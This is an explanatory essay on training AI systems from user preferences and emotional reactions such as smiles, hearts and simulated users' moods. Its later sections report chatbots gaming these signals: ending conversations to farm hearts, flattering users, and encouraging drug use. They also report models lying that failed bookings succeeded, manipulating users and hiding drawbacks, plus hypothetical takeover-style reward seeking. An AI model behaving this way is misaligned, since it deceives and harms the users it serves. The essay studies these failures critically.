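They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected should agree on. A good general-purpose assistant would admit that it is unsure what a user wants, and would help her with a hard choice without claiming to know which option is best. It would respect her deeper values, sometimes over her immediate request, and might refuse to help her harm others. They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, because raters typically judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless,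 rather than whether they want it for themselves. They still think preference matching is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality.

This proposal still faces the difficulties of asking people what they want. Developers would have to find out what people think a good assistant does, and raters can contradict themselves about that too. Agreed standards could also be paternalistic. If most people want assistants to shield the seriously ill from bad news, a dying man who asks for blunt survival figures may not get them.

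On Dworkin's integrity view, following people's preferences might be the more respectful choice. The dying man is entitled to the figures because it is his life, even if they upset him and do him no good. Hersch allows that relying on preferences may show more respect for people's autonomy, but points out that this does not make preferences a better measure of their well-being. Respect for a user's autonomy can therefore be a good reason for a developer to follow her wishes, whether or not doing so is good for her.

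That reason applies to decisions people knowingly make about their own lives. It gives little support to training a system on clicks or thumbs-up ratings, because someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up has not decided that she wants to be flattered from now on.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept much of this, since their ideal assistant also respects autonomy. But the two approaches differ when a user makes an informed request that mainly affects herself and the agreed standards forbid it. Suppose an experienced climber asks for help planning a solo winter ascent that she knows could kill her. A defender of preferences would have the assistant help, while people setting standards for all users might well have it refuse.

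Respect for preferences also needs a rule for people who change their minds. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant in January not to let him order cigarettes, and in March he tells it to order some. He is still competent, so by Dworkin's reasoning the new instruction replaces the old one, even if the assistant has strong evidence that he will regret it. But he gave the January instruction because he expected to ask for cigarettes later.

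## How do AI systems learn from emotional reactions?

An AI system has to estimate what a user wants before it can act on it. People soon tire of being asked, but they keep reacting without any extra effort. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and rebuke automatic doors without intending to teach them anything. A robot vacuum that could interpret the scowl might learn where its owner doesn't want it to go.

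### From a smile to a preference

To learn from a reaction, a system needs a reaction model: an estimate of how likely each reaction is, given what the person values and what just happened. When a reaction occurs, the system uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what the person values:

P(v | x, a) = P(x | v, a) P(v) / Σ P(x | v′, a) P(v′)

Here v is one possibility for what the person values, a is what the system just did, and x is the reaction. P(v) is the probability of v before the reaction, and P(x | v, a) comes from the reaction model. The denominator sums over every possible v, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

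Suppose a chatbot tells a pun to a user who is equally likely to like or dislike puns. She smiles with probability 0.6 if she likes puns and 0.3 if she dislikes them. If she smiles, the probability that she likes puns rises from 50% to 67% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3)). If she doesn't, it falls to 36% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7)).

Each smile doubles the odds, so independent smiles at three different puns raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if she smiles three times at the same pun because she keeps remembering it, the second and third smiles add no evidence and the probability stays at 67%. A system can easily count the same reaction more than once. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second captures a one-second smile 30 times, and a system that treated the pictures as independent would put the odds that she likes puns at about a billion to one. Smiles at different puns may also share a cause, such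 as good news she received that morning.

The reaction model may also be wrong about the user. Some people smile when they are frustrated. If the two probabilities are reversed for one man, he will typically smile at six out of ten jokes of a kind he dislikes and look blank at the other four. The system will then calculate an 87% probability that he likes that kind of joke, and further jokes will tend to raise it.

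### Reactions as implicit choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe for building such models. They treat what a person does as a choice between options, even if she never thinks of it as one. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so a robot can infer that she prefers its stopping to whatever it was about to do. To use the recipe, a developer has to list the options the person had and decide which robot behaviour each one stands for. The probability that she chooses option c is then

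P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is how much she values the behaviour that c stands for. This is Boltzmann rationality extended to any number of options, and β is again how reliably she picks the better one.

The recipe can account for a person's expectations, which a fixed probability of smiling leaves out. Experiments have found that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a reward as a choice of what the robot did, and a punishment as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. If we extend this to smiles, with β at 1, a joke worth 2 to a user makes her smile 73% of the time if she expected one worth 1, but only 27% of the time if she expected one worth 3. A system that ignored her expectations would mistake this difference for a change in how much she liked the joke.

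This approach fits deliberate feedback better than facial expressions. People don't choose to blush, and someone who smiles politely at a joke is choosing what to communicate, which may have little to do with how much she liked it. Jeon and colleagues accept that their account will not cover every kind of feedback, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may end up with worse goals than a designer could have written by hand. Developers can instead learn to interpret smiles and frowns by recording how people react to events whose value to those people is already known.

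### Drawings that make people smile

Some early systems treated a pleasant facial expression as a score to increase, without inferring what people valued. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, did this with Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs. They first had seven people rate 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Higher ratings went with more of the expressions that software labelled contentment (a correlation of .58) and amusement (.55), and less of those it labelled concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41).

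The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches. They trained one network to predict these reactions from the string of numbers that Sketch RNN turns into a drawing, and another to adjust the numbers so that the predicted reaction improved. In a blind test, new viewers showed significantly more amusement and less sadness at the resulting sketches. When viewers chose between two sketches, they preferred the adjusted system's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times.

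The choices are the more convincing result because they don't depend on the expression software. The facial expressions were noisy, though. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures or at their own face on the webcam, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. Expressions also changed as people saw more sketches, and sadness tended to increase. Smiles at the idea of an AI artist have little effect on this experiment's results, because they occur for good and bad sketches alike and mostly average out. They would be a bigger problem for a system trying to learn one person's taste from a few reactions.

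### A driver's pulse as a warning

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used a bodily signal to train a simulated car. When people are startled or anxious, less blood flows to their fingers, and the pulse there gets weaker. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. A neural network learned to predict the pulse's strength from the view through the windscreen, and it predicted a weaker pulse near walls and in tight turns.

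The researchers added this prediction to the reward for the driving task:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The car learned only from the task, such as keeping up its speed, when λ was 1, and only from the predicted pulse when λ was 0. It learned faster from a balanced mixture than from either alone. A likely reason is that a crash occurs only once, at the end of a run, while a driver's pulse weakens as the car nears the wall, even if the car then misses it. The car therefore receives many small warnings about the moves that lead to crashes.

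Fingertip pulse mainly follows arousal, so it cannot distinguish a frightening drive from a thrilling one. This matters little in a maze full of walls, because most of what arouses a driver there is dangerous. The choice of λ, the weight on the task score relative to calm, is a value judgement that can't be determined from pulse data. Suppose taking a corner fast scores 1.0 on the task and 0.2 on calm, while taking it slowly scores 0.6 and 0.9. The fast corner has the higher combined score if λ is 0.75 (0.80 against 0.68), but the slow one does if λ is 0.25 (0.83 against 0.40).

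### Faces in place of button presses

TAMER is a method for training a system through approval and disapproval. A person watches the system act and presses one button for good and another for bad. The system learns to predict these presses and chooses the actions it predicts the person will approve of. Because people take a moment to respond, TAMER spreads the credit for each press over the preceding actions.

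Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent could learn from people's facial expressions instead of button presses. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes teaching a software agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. They told some trainers that the agent would also learn from their faces, and showed some a leaderboard comparing them with friends or relatives training agents in the same room. As in earlier studies, people gave feedback eagerly at first but much less later on.

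The agents learned only from the buttons. Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a trainer had pressed "good" or "bad", much as the EEG interface predicted button presses from brain signals. They tested it on people whose videos were not in its training data. It was right 66% of the time for trainers with neither the leaderboard nor the instruction about faces, and 78% for those with both, compared with about 50% for guessing. The leaderboard and the instruction each made people's faces more expressive, so the highest accuracy came from people who had a reason to exaggerate, unlike someone watching a vacuum cleaner at home.

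The researchers then replayed the training sessions, replacing the real button presses with the network's predictions. In three of the four groups, the agents did only a little better than agents given random feedback. In the group with the most readable faces, they reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct "good" or "bad" every time. The network's task was easier than it would be in everyday use, because it only had to interpret faces at moments when the trainer had pressed a button. In everyday use, a system would also have to work out whether a frown was a reaction to its own behaviour.

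The game score is an imperfect test of whether the agents learned what people wanted. Scores fell partway through training even with perfect "good" and "bad" labels, and the researchers noticed that many trainers had moved on to teaching tricks such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. An agent that went for a mushroom instead of the finish may have been learning what its trainer wanted.

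### Inferring what matters to an observer

Cui and colleagues came closest to the general method. Their volunteers watched a simulated taxi that earned them $6 when it picked up a passenger and lost them $1 when it hit a roadblock or $5 when it hit a parked car. The volunteers held their winnings in poker chips so that gains and losses would feel real, and were told only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Because the researchers knew what each event was worth to the volunteers, they could learn how facial expressions and head movements relate to good and bad events.

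The system then had to work out the ranking of the three events from people's reactions alone. It compared the six possible rankings and raised the probability of those that fitted the reactions better. For example, if a volunteer frowns whenever the taxi hits a roadblock, rankings that put roadblocks first become less likely.

This was hard even for people. The six authors tried it by watching the volunteers' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. On a scale where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0, they averaged .21, and only one of them did significantly better than guessing. The trained system also did better than guessing on new recordings of the same 17 volunteers. With ten new people watching live, in nine sessions it earned more than a taxi acting at random. In seven, it ended up favouring an order that leads to the best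 driving. Comparison with random action is a weak test, and ten people is a small sample, but these people had not been asked to teach anything.

The researchers also found that smiles, which were very common, had no strong connection with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Nods tended to go with good events and furrowed eyebrows with bad ones. Single gestures were also little help in telling the $1 loss from the $5 loss, so a system might learn from a face that something went wrong without learning how badly.

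Timing was also a problem. Most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, some of them early because people could see a crash coming. In a busy game, a frown could easily be about the roadblock just hit or the parked car just ahead. The volunteers were at least watching the screen, whereas someone cooking dinner while a robot tidies the room may be frowning at something unrelated to the robot.

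The learned link between faces and events carried over to a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans from other objects. Using the averaged reactions of 14 volunteers, the system ranked eight of the robot's movements in nearly the right order (.70 on the same scale). This suggests that people's reactions to success and failure are partly similar across tasks. However, averaging over 14 people removes much of the noise, and a household robot with one owner would have only that person's reactions to learn from.

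### Working backwards from an emotion to a goal

The EMPATHIC system interpreted reactions without using what was happening in the game, so the researchers could move it to another task. But the same event can please one person and upset another. According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions come from how people judge an event against their goals, expectations and ability to cope. A student who gets a B is relieved if she feared failing and disappointed if she was counting on an A.

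A system can use this theory to predict a person's emotion from what happened and what she wanted and expected. It can also work backwards from what happened and her emotion to what she probably wanted. Suppose a travel assistant tells a woman that her flight has been cancelled, and she smiles. If 10% of travellers are dreading their trip, and half of those smile at a cancellation compared with 5% of the rest, her smile raises the chance that she was dreading the trip from 10% to 53%. A system that counted smiles as approval would instead conclude that she likes having her flights cancelled.

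A person may also have goals beyond the obvious one. In a televised game, for example, two players might each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player whose opponent steals therefore gets nothing whichever he chose, but we would expect him to feel quite different if he had offered to split than if he had tried to steal. To predict this, a model would have to estimate how much each player cares about money, fairness and his reputation, and what he expected the other to do, and then compare these with the outcome. As with face classifiers, testing such a model against observers' guesses would show whether it reasons about emotions as people do, but not whether it is right about what the players felt.

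The method depends on knowing the situation. In a game show, the rules, choices and prizes are on record. A chatbot knows only what the user has typed, so even with a perfect theory of emotion it can infer the wrong goal. It also has to consider several explanations. A student disappointed with a B may have wanted a higher grade, or may have wanted only a B but promised her parents an A.

*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this chain into a language model. Before replying, the model can write out the facts of the situation and what the user seems to need, then how the user probably judges the situation, then the likely emotion, and then a strategy for the reply. Writing out these steps makes it easier to find where the model went wrong, but the model can still misread what the user needs.

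### Training on the feelings of simulated users

Developers can train language models on reactions from real users, such as hearts, but a training run needs many conversations. Since 2025, some researchers have therefore used a second language model to play the user and report the simulated user's feelings.

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes its next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns. The model's reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8.

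The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. Its average on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, scored the same way, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that led the benchmark in June 2025, scored 82.4. The share of Qwen's conversations that ended very badly, with a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. Qwen's mathematics score barely changed, from 77.8 to 76.6.

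The trained model also praised users more and showed much more empathy, but it still rarely gave advice or analysed the problem. On a scale from −5 for offering solutions to +5 for offering empathy, it moved from the solution end to about +4, as expected given its instructions to improve a friend's mood or bring the friend closer. The change is probably an improvement for someone who wants to complain about a bad day. It could harm the woman whose father has a symptom that needs a doctor tonight, unless the simulated user feels better when told to call the hospital.

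Zhang and colleagues also train with a simulated user, but their reward is not based on mood alone. After each reply, their model predicts how the user's needs, judgements and emotions will change. A judge model scores how plausible the prediction is and how factually reliable the reply is. In role-played conversations about emotional events, the resulting model got a slightly better emotional-state score than one trained with RLVER (4.86 against 4.74). The two scored almost the same in technical support (4.17 and 4.18) and medical consultations (4.08 each). A plausible prediction can still be wrong about a particular person, so checks with real users are still needed.

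### What a simulated user's score is evidence of

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores "verifiable", a word borrowed from training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. They mean that the simulated user follows explicit steps to reach each score, based on its personality, its goals and the conversation. This usefully makes the scores consistent and open to inspection, but it doesn't establish that they are valid, because there is no person whose feelings could show that a score of 80 should have been 40.

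The simulated user serves as the reaction model in the earlier formula. It gives a language model's estimate of how someone with a certain background would react, which depends on the model used and how the researchers instruct it. Unless they state otherwise, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to play the user in both training and testing. A higher score therefore shows that the trained model became better at drawing positive reactions from DeepSeek-V3 in that role. When the researchers made the simulated user more demanding and more reserved, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, and real people differ in more ways than these two.

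Wang and colleagues report that the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of how empathetic individual replies are. This supports using the scores to compare existing models. It is weaker support for using them as a reward, because training may produce replies that raise the score without raising what the questionnaire measures. The researchers found that one such shortcut, writing longer replies, did not explain the gains, but flattery would need a separate check.

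One advantage of simulated users over real ones is that researchers write the hidden intention themselves, so they know what the user is supposed to want and can test whether a model discovers it. They can also repeat a conversation about grief a thousand times without upsetting anyone. This makes simulation a good way to find models that ignore what a user is asking for, before real people talk to them.

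To test how well the scores apply to real people, researchers could have volunteers talk to the original and the trained model without knowing which is which, then ask how they feel at the end and again a week later. They could also give the simulated user a volunteer's background and the transcript, and compare its score with the volunteer's own. If the simulated scores matched the volunteers' scores at the end of the conversation but not a week later, the simulation would predict people's immediate reactions fairly well but would poorly predict how the conversation affected them over time.

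## What happens when an AI system is trained to produce positive reactions?

Once developers can predict reactions such as a smile, a heart or a simulated user's mood, they can train a system to produce more positive ones. The training rewards whatever produces those reactions, whether or not the person ends up better off. Researchers argued about the consequences long before anyone could build such a system.

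### Hibbard's machines and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making human happiness the goal of machines far more intelligent than people. He thought fixed laws of robot behaviour would fail because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. He suggested starting with simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build this recognition into more powerful machines as a reward signal, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth.

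Hibbard already saw a danger that a machine that maximized average happiness might earn reward from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people rate their happiness at 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the third person dies. Hibbard wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned on a mailing list that a drug causing euphoria would meet such a machine's goal, and so would huge numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that connected happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his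 wife's voice, but this had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

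Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is different from deciding which category they belong in. Suppose the training photographs show smiles, labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. A rule that counts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does a rule that counts anything shaped like a smile. The photographs include nothing that the two rules would label differently, so they can't be used to determine which rule the developers meant. The machine could detect every difference between a face and a molecule and still have a reward that counts both as smiles. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that the developers couldn't easily correct this later, because by the time a machine could make molecular smiley faces, their vast number would outweigh the developers' frowns.

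Hibbard's reply looks more plausible now than it did in 2006. Current language models can explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person, so a reward based on such a model would be less likely to count one as the other. But a system that understands what its developers meant will act on that understanding only if its training rewards doing so.

Yudkowsky also had an objection that applies even if the machine recognizes human smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it could get far more smiles by wiring people's faces to smile permanently.

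In 2004, Hibbard proposed that machines keep relearning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. Yudkowsky thought a machine could manufacture agreement as easily as smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his idea was flawed, though he still rejected the smiley-face argument. He wrote that the real problem was that the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy.

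### Noise, gaming and influence

A system can raise people's reactions without raising their welfare as much, or at all, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

The mildest problem is noise. Suppose a heart-prediction score correlates with welfare at 0.5, and a developer selects replies that score 3 standard deviations above average. If the relationship is linear, the expected welfare of those replies is only 1.5 standard deviations above average (0.5 × 3). Users still gain, but half as much as the score suggests. If both quantities follow a bell curve, only about 4% of the selected replies will be worse for users than an average reply. A more accurate signal would bring the gain in welfare closer to the gain in score.

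Gaming the signal is worse because welfare can fall while the signal rises. Suppose a chatbot has ten units of effort to divide between help and flattery. Each unit of help adds 1 to the signal and 1 to welfare, while each unit of flattery adds 2 to the signal and subtracts 0.5 from welfare. Training for the signal favours putting all ten units into flattery, which produces a signal of 20 and a welfare of −5. Putting all ten into help would produce a signal of 10 and a welfare of 10.

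A developer may not be able to foresee this from past data. If the untrained chatbot rarely flattered anyone, the replies that got the best reactions were mostly helpful, so reactions correlated well with welfare. Training then changes which replies the chatbot gives, and the old correlation no longer applies. A second measure can help if flattery doesn't raise it too. Developers use reactions because they can't measure welfare directly. If they could, and added it to the reward with weight w, a helpful reply would earn 1 + w and a flattering one 2 − 0.5w, so training would favor the helpful reply once w exceeded two thirds.

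Hibbard conceded the problem of influence, in which the system changes what the person wants or approves of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using an imagined user called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, ten steps of conspiracy theories score −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800, whereas by his original standards the total would be −1,000.

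Carroll and colleagues write the two ways of scoring as

real-time total = Σ R_θt(a_t)

initial total = Σ R_θ0(a_t)

Here a_t is what the system does at step t, and R_θ is how a person in state of mind θ rates it. The real-time total uses Bob's state of mind at each step, and the initial total uses his state of mind at the start. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time come closest to using the real-time total, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Bob's later approval is sincere, so measuring it more accurately would not reveal a problem.

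*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard's 2012 redesign, uses something like the initial total. One system only observes people and models what each person values. A second system then acts in the world, and judges each possible future by having the models of present-day people explore it and rate it from 0 to 1. Making people easier to please doesn't raise a future's score, because the changed people's ratings don't count. Creating new people who are easy to please doesn't raise it either, because the list of people whose ratings count is fixed in advance. Raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one, which favours the people who are worst off.

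This would protect Bob as he is now, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his values, the system would keep showing them to him, since that is what he currently wants. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and they give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that encourages a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them at the start. Hibbard planned for the system to relearn people's values regularly. That helps if Bob changes his mind on his own, but it gives the system no reason to help him do so.

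Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose ratings count, such as those of the person's past, present or final self. Each either rewarded influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that in many situations the system could only do nothing. They also point out that the numbers in Bob's case could fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a teenager might hate his first months of piano lessons and later be glad of them. So we can't tell teaching from manipulation by ratings alone. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard left open how people today would judge futures in which their values have changed.

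### Meta trains a chatbot for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a version of the chatbot to earn more hearts and tested it on real users.

The researchers first trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, 10% of them with hearts so that the model had enough to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, the model's average score correlated at .95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

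They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. For all three, the training also gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score, learned from expert raters, and 0.3 to a safety score. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
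| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million replies. The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

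Han and colleagues report a helpfulness loss of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts those differences into preference rates. If the published scores are on the model's original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

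The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues found the likely cause in their training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well. The goodbye accompanies their satisfaction without causing it, but the reward model could not make that distinction.

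This is gaming, and it gives Yudkowsky some support on a small scale. The training rewarded the model for saying goodbye to someone who had typed gibberish, even though a model of that size could probably have explained, if asked, that this doesn't help them.

The goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts, though. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each of those extra replies was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the total would have risen by only about 2%. The other 26 points must have come from something else, perhaps the tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

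It is harder to say whether the new tone was good for users. A lonely man may feel better after a warm reply, which is a benefit on any theory of welfare that includes pleasant experience. But the researchers found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so warm but false reassurance could easily score higher than an accurate prognosis. The model also tended to penalize appropriate refusals, because users rarely react to refusals with hearts.

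### Does coming back show that people are better off?

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A user whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The researchers controlled for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day.

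An 8% increase in the odds of returning would raise a 40% return rate to only about 42%. A difference of 10 percentage points in hearts is also 100 times the average rate of 0.1%. The aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 points, which would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02% even if hearts caused people to return.

Hearts probably don't cause people to return. Someone who likes chatting with an AI will give more hearts and come back more often, whichever version she talks to. A chatbot that says goodbye more often may get more hearts without anyone liking it more. Comparing retention between the three groups in the live test would have been a much better check, but the published results are about hearts.

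Even a causal link would not show whether users benefit. A user's choice to return reveals a preference at most, and Allcott and colleagues' experiments suggest that people often use apps more than they would like. A good answer can also lower retention. If the chatbot tells the woman with the sick father exactly whom to call, she may have no reason to come back.

The retention evidence therefore supports using hearts to predict which users will stay, which matters to Meta's business. Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimize users' true satisfaction, although they later call hearts "a solid proxy" for it. To validate hearts as a measure of welfare, they would need to ask users some weeks later how they were doing, and check that hearts still predicted the answers after a model had been trained to get more hearts.

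### Facebook and the angry emoji

Facebook had already tried using emoji reactions to decide what people see. It added five reactions to the "like": "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". According to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, Facebook's ranking system counted each of these as five likes from 2017 onwards, so 30 angry reactions raised a post's score more than 100 likes did. The company reasoned that posts with many emoji reactions kept people engaged.

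Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave all five new reactions the same weight, rather than singling out anger as the headline suggests, and that engineers were trying to account for the stronger feeling behind an emoji. This is fair, but it doesn't make the formula a good one. In effect, the weights measured how strongly people felt (arousal) and ignored whether the feeling was positive or negative (valence), so a post that infuriated people gained as much as one they loved.

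One Facebook employee warned that giving angry reactions extra weight could lead to more controversial than agreeable content and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The Post reported that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, adds that users said in surveys that they disliked seeing the angry emoji on their own posts.

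Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji and eventually set it to zero. According to the summary, the reduction limited the spread of the harmful posts. According to a blogger's digest of the Post's report, *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, going to zero had no effect on engagement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that "angry" was the least used of the emoji, so removing its weight may have changed the ranking of too few posts to show up in overall engagement. If that isn't the explanation, the result is encouraging, because it suggests a platform can stop rewarding anger without losing engagement. The other emoji lost some of their weight but still counted for more than a like.

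When Facebook set one weight to zero, it made a value judgement about which feelings a feed should reward. It could do this because its emoji record different feelings separately. A system trained on clicks or viewing time receives the same signal from an angry reader as from a delighted one, so it has no separate weight for anger that could be set to zero.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to harm people to get a thumbs-up. Because testing this on real users would be unethical, the study used language models to play the users. It repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

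In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for help booking a trip. The booking tool failed without their seeing it, and they tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned the error. Other users asked about politics and liked it when the chatbot agreed with them. The model behaved well in almost all cases at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

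In a fourth setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and asked the chatbot for advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it. The researchers argue that this feedback can affect a model even when it is rare. When only 2% of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning they approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

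Training on user feedback can teach a model to give harmful encouragement even when few users reward it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give +1 for harmful encouragement and −1 for good advice, and the other 980 do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice scores 960, but a model that can tell the groups apart scores 1,000 by giving each group what it rewards, so training favours treating them differently. In the experiment, the gameable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its reply.

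### Attempts to prevent and detect the harm

Williams and colleagues also mixed standard safety examples into the training data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these made up 75% of the data, though it scored better on safety benchmarks. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never realize that the chatbot had manipulated them into not booking.

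Benchmarks for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored about the same after training as before, presumably because the benchmark questions didn't resemble those users' messages. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, so it doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But developers can't treat a model's stated concern for users as a sign that it is safe.

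The experiment used small models from 2024, although the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What researchers have found since

Later work has mostly been about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. This is a milder problem than encouraging drug use, but it affects many more people. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. This doesn't show that training on approval caused the difference, since models also learn to be agreeable from the text they are trained on.

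*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how flaws in human feedback can lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. It analyses two stages separately, first how a reward model picks up bias from people's judgements, and then what happens when training optimises more strongly for that fixed reward.

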